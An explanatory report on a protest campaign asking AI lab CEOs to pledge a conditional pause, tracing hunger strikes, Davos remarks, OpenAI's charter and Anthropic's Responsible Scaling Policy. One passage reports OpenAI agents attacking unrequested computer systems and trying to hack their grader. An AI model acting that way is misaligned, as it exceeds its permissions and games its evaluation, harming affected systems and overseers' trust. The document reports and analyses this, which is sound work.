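# The demand that AI company CEOs pledge to pause if every other lab pauses

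## What the pledge asks, and of whom

On 21 March 2026, supporters of the protest group Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco past the offices of three leading artificial intelligence companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On its event page, the group demanded that each company's chief executive "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same" (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The organisers also asked the three executives, "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?"

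Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building stronger ones. The companies that do this work are known in the field as labs. A pause would temporarily halt the work but leave models already on the market in use. In the pledge, a CEO says they would pause later if every other lab did too. The marchers weren't asking any lab to stop that Saturday.

### The parts of the promise

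The organisers asked each CEO for a public statement, and their event page mentions no contract, board vote or penalty. The pledge is therefore easy to make, since a post on social media would do, but it is unclear how far it would bind the company or the next CEO.

The pledge would stop development of new models but leave existing ones in use. Two days before the march, its organiser, Michaël Trazzi (2026), wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, a thread of short forum posts, of asking the CEOs whether they would stop "developing new frontier models". Someone who writes code with an existing model would notice nothing at first. But the organisers set no threshold above which a model counts as frontier, no length for the pause and no test for ending it. Two CEOs could therefore answer yes to the March question and mean different things. One could take the promise to cover only large new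 training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, while the other could take it to cover further training of a model already on sale.

The wording of the condition varies most. In the demand, the condition is that "every other lab" pauses. In the question, it is that every other major company in the world does, and in Trazzi's post, that every other major lab "credibly does the same". The fullest version is in an earlier draft of the event page. There, Stop The AI Race (2026) called the idea a "pause in principle", in which a CEO promises to halt frontier work if all other labs worldwide credibly halt theirs, "with independent auditors ensuring compliance".

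The differences in wording change what would trigger the pledge. "Major" lets a lab disregard a start-up with a few dozen chips. "In the world" includes Chinese companies, and by July Trazzi's wording named China explicitly. "Credibly" means that a rival's announcement is not enough by itself. The more labs the condition covers, the safer the promise is for the CEO who makes it, and the less likely it is to take effect. Under the plain March wording, if a single lab anywhere doesn't pause, all the others are released from the pledge.

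The promise must also be public, because it can only work if other people hear it and act on it. Rivals can't count on a promise they haven't heard, and employees and journalists can't hold a CEO to it. Trazzi told a local television reporter that "everyone agreeing on this conditional pause" would come first, and then enforcement (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

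Such a narrow demand is unusual for a protest march, and it drew at least some people who would not otherwise have come. Sloan (2026), who describes the group's July march in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the "elegance" of the demand and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

### The labs and their leaders

The organisers named four labs on the March event page.

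| Lab | Best-known product | Leader in March 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Dario Amodei, CEO | No change |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Sam Altman, CEO | No change |
| xAI | Grok | Elon Musk, CEO | Now called SpaceXAI; Musk still heads it |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Demis Hassabis, CEO | Hassabis is chair; Koray Kavukcuoglu runs daily operations |

The three companies on the route are linked through their founders. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, was its biggest early donor and left its board in 2018, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Researchers who broke away from OpenAI started Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and announced its merger with SpaceX, his rocket company, on 2 February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, so xAI was already part of a much larger business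 when the marchers arrived. xAI took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

The March protest route did not include Google DeepMind. Protesters, including hunger strikers, had put the question to Hassabis in September 2025, and according to the organisers, he had since said he would be open to a conditional pause. For the second march, Stop The AI Race (2026) kept the demand word for word and put the question to Hassabis, Amodei and Altman.

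On 5 August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis was giving up the CEO title to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the lab as a senior vice president who reports to Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). The demand is addressed to CEOs, and it isn't obvious whose promise would now count, because Hassabis is the one who has answered the question, Kavukcuoglu runs the lab, and Pichai heads the company that pays for it.

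It is also unsettled which other companies count as "every other lab" and would have to stop. The March event page does not list them. Candidates include Meta and several Chinese developers.

### Why campaigners want a pause

The campaigners worry most about AI systems that do AI research. To build a new model, people think up experiments, write code, run tests and decide what to try next. If AI systems come to do most of that work, each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

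Safety work might not speed up at the same rate. Someone still has to find out how each new model behaves when nobody is watching and whether it accepts correction. If capabilities advance far enough ahead of that work, developers could end up with systems whose aims they don't know and which they can't reliably stop. People in this debate call this loss of control. Trazzi told Campbell that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself endangers humanity, with risks including extinction, and that the lab CEOs themselves say the risk is real.

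Staff at the labs have since said much the same about the mechanism. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they warned that automated research could carry capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. By September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared one that was more capable and just as badly behaved.

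None of this measures how likely the worst outcome is, and not everyone who signed or wrote these documents concluded that development should stop. But by the autumn the campaigners and at least one of the CEOs they had marched on were describing the same danger in nearly the same terms.

### Why the labs say they cannot stop alone

The usual explanation for why AI developers who are worried about their systems don't stop building them is competition, both between companies and between countries. The organisers quoted Amodei on both in an earlier draft of the event page. He admitted losing sleep over the "incredible market race" between the top companies, and said that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace."

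If one lab stops alone, the reasoning goes, its customers, investors and researchers can move to competitors that carry on. The companies that cared least about stopping still build the most capable models, perhaps a little later. The lab that stopped gives up a lot for very little added safety. Covering the employees' statement in July, Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that a lab slowing down unilaterally would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the labs wanted government-backed rules under which somebody could verify that a slowdown was happening. *Pacing the Frontier* described each company, and each country, as under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

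This argument is convenient for people who profit from carrying on, but the campaigners mostly accepted it. Stop The AI Race wrote that slowing down "requires coordination, not unilateral action". The pledge follows from that concession. If competition is the only reason a lab continues, its CEO gives up nothing by promising to stop once the competition stops. A CEO who declines must have some other reason, and asking for the pledge is a way to bring it into the open.

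The commercial reason is much easier to remove than the international one, though. Promises from the four labs in the table would go a long way towards ending the race among them, but would not stop a Chinese lab from continuing to train. Amodei said in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead those in authoritarian countries, and that slowing further becomes a security risk (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On that view, a promise to pause if labs worldwide pause is acceptable, but a promise that depends only on American rivals may not be.

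### What the pledge is not

A unilateral pause is a halt by one lab whatever the others do. Anthropic had once promised something close to this, a pause if its AI became too dangerous, and the organisers complained in March that it had dropped the commitment the month before. That commitment depended on the state of Anthropic's own models, while the pledge depends on what every other lab does. A lab could therefore make the pledge, see alarming results in its own tests, and keep training without breaking its word.

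A government ban takes the decision away from the companies. Berkowitz reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing in September to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Voluntary promises are attractive because they need no legislation, but no agency enforces them. Stop the AI Race has also sought government action. In mid-September, Trazzi announced a march to call on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

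Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve while development continues. It is the proposal most easily mistaken for a pause, because the same people discuss both and the CEOs have warmed to it. Amodei said explicitly that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; the aim is to give companies time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have. The employees who signed the July statement made a more modest request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei continued to reject a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the sequel of 30 November, in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A CEO can therefore fully endorse pacing without giving the answer the marchers wanted.

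### The open letter of 2023

Campaigners had asked for a joint halt before. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including an early one from Musk, but no pause followed. Six months later its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had already argued that a public commitment by all labs would relieve the competitive pressure on each. But the letter called on every lab to stop at once, and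 did not ask each CEO the smaller question of whether they would stop if the rest did.

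## September 2025 to January 2026: the first demand and the answers at Davos

Trazzi put that smaller question to Hassabis in September 2025, while on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He got the idea of a hunger strike from another protester, in San Francisco, who was demanding much more.

### Two hunger strikes

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, stopped eating on 1 September and set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street. That day he handed the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

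Reichstadter's demand was unconditional. In the statements that he, Sheremet and Trazzi put out during the strikes, he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and staff "to immediately stop their reckless actions", repair the harm they had done and do all they could to end the race. He told the Standard that he also wanted the company to use its resources to seek a global halt through international negotiations, and wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

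Trazzi began his hunger strike on 5 September. He was 29, and had worked for three years on AI safety research before turning to films and interviews on the subject. Remmelt (2025) reposted his opening statement the next day in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Much of the statement is close to Reichstadter's wording, with the same general call to stop the race. But it ends with a narrower request, that Hassabis state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so".

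Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam, joined him on the third day and made the same request. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI after deciding that the main problem was the companies' haste rather than anything technical. He said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

Hassabis could have met Trazzi's demand in an afternoon without stopping any training runs, whereas Anthropic would have had to give up its main business to meet Reichstadter's. Trazzi chose his demand partly because it was easier to meet. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he wanted something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might realistically accept within weeks.

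People mixed up the two demands anyway. Trazzi complained to Waite that many people thought he was asking DeepMind to stop the next day. The Standard made the opposite mistake and reported that Reichstadter, like Trazzi, wanted a halt if other companies halted too.

Trazzi's strike was the shortest. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he was ending it after a fainting episode and advice from two doctors. Sheremet and Reichstadter were still fasting that Saturday, when a Standard reporter sat in on a video call in which Reichstadter coached Sheremet, the younger man, on vitamins and electrolytes. Reichstadter said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, a much smaller demand than the one he was making of the company.

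The Standard reported that Anthropic had not publicly responded to Reichstadter after two weeks. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind immediately answered a request for comment for Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025). In London, researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, though Waite saw many more walk past looking at the floor. Trazzi wrote an open letter to Hassabis. He said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed it on and that "we can assume he's now read it".

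Some people who shared the strikers' fears thought a hunger strike was the wrong tactic, since a company was unlikely to give in to a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that this criticism fitted the San Francisco strike better than his own, because Hassabis could reasonably grant what he was asking. Some months later he released a 22-minute documentary about the London strike, and in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* he offered it as a fuller answer to one of the sceptics, Mikhail Samin. He mentioned press coverage and support from DeepMind employees, which are real results for a protest by three people but don't include a statement from Hassabis.

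### From statements to a pause

Trazzi argued that a few sentences from CEOs could lead to a pause. "This isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress," he wrote in a first-person piece for Business Insider (2025). If the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all committed, "real restraint becomes possible". He told the same outlet in an interview that once enough leaders had made the statement publicly, "you get global coordination around a pause". He described the statement to Waite as a first step towards arranging a future halt, which an international agreement would ideally enforce.

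In Trazzi's account, the statements come first, then some kind of coordination, then an enforced halt. He did not say how many leaders would be enough, or who would turn their public statements into a negotiation. The condition in his open letter covers all the major AI companies "in the West and China", so promises from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have obliged any of the three to stop. The promises would have shown that at least those three companies were not insisting on a race. That might have made it easier for a government to propose an agreement, though it would still have fallen short of global coordination.

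Trazzi also worded the demand in two different ways in the first days of the strike. In the opening statement and the open letter, he called on Hassabis to halt the *development* of frontier models, but in both Business Insider articles he called for a promise not to *release* any more of them. A lab could keep the promise about releases and still train stronger models and use them internally, including for AI research, the use that worries the campaigners most. Rivals and the public would also know less about what the lab had, because most outsiders learn what a model can do when it is released. A promise about releases is much easier to check than one about development, which may be a reason to prefer it, but Trazzi did not make that argument. By March 2026 the organisers had settled on development.

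Much of the pressure behind the demand came from what the CEOs had already said. In 2023 Hassabis and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sheremet told Waite that Hassabis "has said that everyone might die", which is stronger than what Hassabis signed, and that people who say such things should act accordingly. Reichstadter made the same complaint about Amodei, but he wanted Anthropic to simply stop, so a conditional promise would not meet his demand. It is awkward for someone who signed the statement to refuse even a conditional promise, or to explain why one should be sufficient.

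### Hassabis: "I think so"

Four months later, Hassabis gave a journalist something like the answer Trazzi wanted. On 20 January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause if every other large AI company were ready to pause work on bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and to let society adjust.

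"I think so," Hassabis said. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright wrote that AI safety advocates had applauded the answer online, but he was less impressed because nobody expected the other companies to be willing to pause any time soon.

Hassabis's answer is closer to the pledge than anything else he or Amodei said in Davos. Chang asked about a pause rather than a slower pace, and her question included the same condition as the pledge. But she asked whether he would *advocate* a pause, which a CEO can do for years while training the next model, whereas the pledge requires the CEO to say what the company will do. People also say "I think so" when they are thinking aloud, so it would be hard to hold Google to it.

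Hassabis then said he had always hoped that researchers would work together on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as it came close. AGI here means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and Hassabis gave it an even chance of arriving by 2030. He wanted an international institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved. This might well be safer than a race between companies, but it is not a pause, because scientists there would still be taking the final steps to AGI, which are frontier development.

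He then qualified this, saying that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". He said the agreement could be "at least on some kind of minimum standards", and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Strictly, this did not retract Hassabis's answer. Chang had asked about a pause by every big company in the world, and he replied that a partial one would be useless. Trazzi's letter, which referred to the West and China, had set the same condition. Hassabis had reason to insist on it, since he thought the leading Chinese companies were perhaps only six months behind, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview. He also said, however, that they had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier.

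Hassabis's remark about minimum standards is harder to reconcile with the pledge. If the world agreed that every new model must pass certain safety tests before release, there would be minimum standards without a pause. He may have meant that a pause must be based on such an agreement, or that the standards alone would satisfy him. He also spoke of nations agreeing, whereas the pledge depends only on what labs do. If every lab stopped without a government agreement, the pledge would take effect, but it isn't clear that Hassabis would consider his own condition met.

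His answer was still a change from 2023, when Hassabis declined to sign that year's open letter. He thought a six-month halt would be pointless without China and with nobody to monitor it. He also thought a long moratorium could do harm, because chips and data centres would keep improving while AI research stood still. By the time research resumed, many more people would have the computing power to build something dangerous, and the few leading developers who knew one another would no longer be the ones who mattered. That objection holds even if everyone pauses, and it also applies to a pledge with no agreed way of ending the pause. He did not raise it with Chang.

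The organisers credited their campaign for Hassabis's reply. "Public pressure works," Stop The AI Race wrote in the earlier draft of the March event page. They may be right, since Chang's question had almost the same form as Trazzi's and the strike had been in the news. But neither Chang nor Hassabis mentioned the strike in the exchange that Wright quoted, and Hassabis presented his answer as a view he was already "on record" as holding. He seems to have used the question to recommend his CERN idea, which he had been talking about for some time.

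### Amodei: "very confident that we can work out"

Amodei and Hassabis appeared together on the same day, in a session called "The Day After AGI". Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired it. *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* (2026), a news report, dates the session to 20 January. The World Economic Forum published a transcript made by speech-recognition software and warned that it may contain errors.

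Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about timing, which helps explain what Amodei said about slowing down. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, or a little longer. He expected models to take over most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months and then speed up the research behind their own successors, though chip manufacturing and training time would slow this somewhat. Hassabis thought it would take five to ten years. He said machines can easily check whether code runs or a proof holds, but testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment, and AI systems still could not come up with good scientific questions of their own.

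Hassabis was the first to bring up a slowdown. While discussing jobs, public fear and competition between the United States and China, he said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get this right. He added, "But that would require some coordination." Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own.

A few minutes later Amodei returned to this unprompted, asking why not slow down to Hassabis's timeline if his own estimate of one to two years was right. Minton Beddoes told him that he could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. But if the United States did not sell them chips, he said, the contest would no longer be between the US and China but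 between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

That is a prediction about how a negotiation would go. Amodei did not say what he would offer, and the word "pause" does not come up. He wished that one or two years could stretch into five or ten, which would be a drastic form of pacing.

His condition also differs from the one in the pledge, which requires Chinese labs to stop, so someone has to persuade them and then check that they have. Amodei's condition requires only that they fall far enough behind, which they needn't agree to. One government could bring this about by refusing to export chips, provided that Chinese companies could not smuggle in or make enough chips themselves. So Amodei was asking for less than the marchers were. But his condition would allow only a slowdown. If American labs stopped indefinitely while Chinese labs kept working, the Chinese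 labs would eventually erase any lead that the export controls had created.

When Amodei spoke, President Trump was easing the ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China and was about to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors there. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Amodei called this "crazy" in an interview that day. So his offer to work things out with Hassabis depended on a decision that neither of them controlled and that was going against him. He was also using the slowdown partly to argue for export controls, which he had long supported, though this does not make the remark insincere.

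Amodei's statements in the two appearances are in some tension. On the panel, he said adversaries were building the technology at a similar pace. In the Bloomberg interview, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), he said that Chinese models had never really caught up and that Anthropic had almost never lost a deal to one. These can both be true, since a rival can progress at a similar pace while remaining behind. But if American labs were comfortably ahead, they already had some room to slow down before any change in chip policy, and Minton Beddoes's suggestion deserved a longer answer than it got.

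"Me and Demis" also leaves out OpenAI, xAI and Meta. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei had named Google and OpenAI as the two companies Anthropic actually competed with for business customers. On the panel, he may have been using Hassabis, who was sitting next to him, as shorthand for all his Western rivals, or he may have meant the phrase literally. According to Chiang's notes on another Davos interview, in *Read With Me*, Amodei said he had known Hassabis for 15 years and thought him a good person. In the same interview he contrasted AI companies run by scientists with those run by people from the social media generation. His trust in Hassabis is not much evidence that he could reach an agreement with Altman or Musk.

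Minton Beddoes challenged Amodei to slow down alone, and he explained why he would not. Nobody on the panel asked him what Chang had asked Hassabis, and his answer about chips does not show what he would do if every other lab in the world stopped.

At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for AGI to take a little longer. "I would prefer that," either Hassabis or Amodei replied. "I think that would be better for the world." Minton Beddoes pointed out that "you guys could do something about that", but the time was up. The World Economic Forum's transcript attributes the reply to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* credits it to Amodei. The transcript's attribution fits the conversation a little better, since Hassabis had just been speaking, but transcription software can easily confuse two voices.

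Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, largely took the two men at their word. He described them as trapped, each preferring to slow down but unwilling to do it alone, and thought they were pleading for someone to step in. The timing was poor. That same week in Davos, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a "rupture" in the world order and said that the institutions countries relied on to solve problems together were under threat. Hashim's account is sympathetic, and probably right about governments, but it omits that the two men could have said plainly, without any government's involvement, what their own companies would do if the others stopped.

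### How the organisers quoted them

Stop the AI Race cited both men on its event pages, and its paraphrases changed from one version to the next.

The organisers reported Hassabis's answer fairly. The earlier draft of the March page said that he was open to stopping if every other lab stopped, and that he saw international coordination as one of the main obstacles. On the page for the second march, Stop The AI Race shortened this to say that he would "be open to a conditional pause". "Open to" is a reasonable paraphrase of his "I think so", but the shorter version leaves out his insistence that the whole world agree and his further remarks about minimum standards and a shared laboratory. The organisers did not claim that he had made the pledge, and they asked him again.

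According to the earlier draft, Amodei told the Davos audience that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. In the panel transcript, Amodei does not mention meeting Hassabis or pausing, and the obstacle he describes is Chinese access to chips, not a lack of coordination between the two of them.

The second march's page has a milder version, in which Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The organisers put those words in quotation marks, but they are not in the panel transcript either. The transcript has "very confident that we can work out". A second rendering of the panel, also by Stellar Moments, has the same wording as the transcript, so an error by the Forum's software is unlikely to explain the difference.

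Besides the Bloomberg interview, Amodei spoke in Davos that week to the Wall Street Journal and, on 22 January, to CNBC, which released the conversation as Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026). The summary of the Bloomberg interview has no remark about slowing down with Hassabis. He could have used the phrase in one of the other conversations, and the organisers do not say which appearance they meant. More probably, someone paraphrased the line from the panel from memory. "Figure something out" and "work out" mean much the same, and without quotation marks the organisers' version would be a reasonable paraphrase, except that it omits the part about chips.

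The "right now" version is the more serious error because it turns a hope of slowing down into an offer to pause. In the same draft, the organisers asked Amodei to make coordination possible "by publicly committing to stop if others do the same". That would have been a small step if he had said he would meet Hassabis and agree to pause. Given what he did say, he would have had to go from slowing down to stopping, and to replace a condition about American chip exports with one about what other labs did.

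## February and March 2026: the companies' written promises and the rally

Besides the remarks from Davos, the organisers of the March rally cited two written promises. They wrote that OpenAI's charter already committed the company to stop competing if another lab was closer to AGI, and that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" a commitment to pause. Both claims are partly right, but neither company's document ever contained a pledge to pause if every other lab did.

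### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In the charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project was about to reach AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

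The organisers' summary omits most of these conditions. The clause does not apply if another lab is closer to AGI than OpenAI but both are still far away, or if OpenAI thinks the leading lab is reckless or has bad values. The charter names no outside judge, so a management that didn't want to stop competing could decide that its rival wasn't safety-conscious enough.

The time condition was arguably close to being met by the time of the march. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Amodei went further in Davos, where he said AI might be better than humans at everything within a year or two. If OpenAI had believed him, and believed that Anthropic would get there first, it would have had to ask whether Anthropic was value-aligned and safety-conscious. It did not announce that it was doing so. OpenAI also wrote in the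 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over how AGI turns out, which gives it a reason to keep up with other labs until the clause applies.

The bigger difference is that the pledge would have all the labs stop, while the charter would have OpenAI help another lab keep going. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as being about assisting other organisations with safety "instead of racing with them". This might make AGI safer, since the leader would have one fewer competitor behind it and could take more time. It might also speed the leader up by giving it access to OpenAI's researchers and computing power. The clause is decent evidence that OpenAI once accepted, in writing, that it might have to give up the race for the sake of safety, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would pause.

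The clause remains in OpenAI's charter, which survived the company's restructuring in 2025 and was still on its website in late June 2026. But on 26 April, five weeks after the march, Altman (2026) set out five principles to guide the company's work in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat the promise to stop competing or mention the charter. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named these five as its guiding principles. It is hard to tell whether anyone at OpenAI still considers the older promise binding.

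The organisers also accused OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments as it turned into a for-profit corporation. The company's tax filings offer some support for this. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times over nine filings and had removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". A mission statement doesn't oblige a company to do anything in particular, so the changes are a sign of shifting priorities more than a broken commitment. Anthropic's case is more serious because its promise was specific.

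### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and eleven others have since adopted similar ones.

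The original policy was a series of if-then rules. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. It also set out the protections that had to be in place before a model reached each level, which it called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its staff tested new models to see how close they were to the next level. If a model was about to reach that level and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic was to stop developing and deploying the model until they were. Anthropic described the policy as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

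This was a promise of a unilateral pause, with an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company made the exception much broader, allowing itself to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent ones, as long as it also pressed the US government to regulate. By 2026 competition was intense enough that Anthropic could probably have used this exception.

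The company could also rewrite the policy. The CEO and the official responsible for the RSP propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic had used this power several times before 2026. In October 2024, according to its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and admitted to some small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security measures, then the next level up, did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. These changes were modest, but they show that Anthropic's main obligation was to tell the public when it changed its mind.

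### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which removed the language that implied a pause whenever the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. The new version divided the old commitments into things Anthropic would do whatever its competitors did, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

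The most demanding measures went into the second group. One is a security standard meant to protect a model from theft even by a hostile state. Another applies to models that can automate AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely, the company would have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Version 3.0 has a single, higher threshold for automated research, at which Anthropic only recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety.

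Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its most important internal models as well as public ones. It promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap too, with goals that it does not regard as hard commitments.

Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor repeated the remark the next day without naming him. In its policy, Anthropic made the familiar argument against stopping alone. If one developer stopped, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

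A second reason had less to do with competitors. A rule that makes a company pause when its model reaches a threshold also gives the company a reason to decide that the model hasn't reached it. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the justifications for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained Anthropic's reasoning in a blog post.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, but Anthropic dropped the threshold just as it was becoming hard to say that its models were below it. Anthropic may have been honest about a bad test, or it may have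 changed the rule before a model crossed the threshold. The public documents are consistent with both explanations.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading lab would have been a believable warning because of the sacrifice involved, and it might have pushed governments to act. An alarming Risk Report would not have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an open admission of this to a promise that Anthropic would have evaded by using the escape clause or persuading itself that the added risk was small.

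Williams and Freund also argued that if the trouble is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for rules that bind every company, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". The pledge the marchers were about to demand is another way to address the same problem, and it doesn't need legislation. Anthropic had explained at length why it would not promise to pause alone, and the pledge would require it to pause only if every other lab did too.

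### Appendix A: promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic had already written some conditional promises of this kind. A one-page appendix to Version 3.0, "Commitments Related to Competitors", describes three situations in which the company's duties depend on what other developers do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or loses its lead |
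| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

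The first two situations include a promise to delay, which is why the appendix resembles the pledge. But Anthropic's promise depends on how far behind its competitors are, or how careful they are, not on whether they have stopped.

If every other lab in the world paused and Anthropic neither had a highly capable model nor was about to have one, nothing in the appendix would make it slow down. If it did have one, it would now be the clear leader, and the first commitment would require it to wait until it could make a strong argument for safety. It could then continue training while the other labs remained paused. Under the pledge, it would have to stop in both cases. If competitors keep developing but do so carefully, the appendix commits Anthropic to being at least as careful, whereas the pledge requires nothing of a lab until all the others have stopped.

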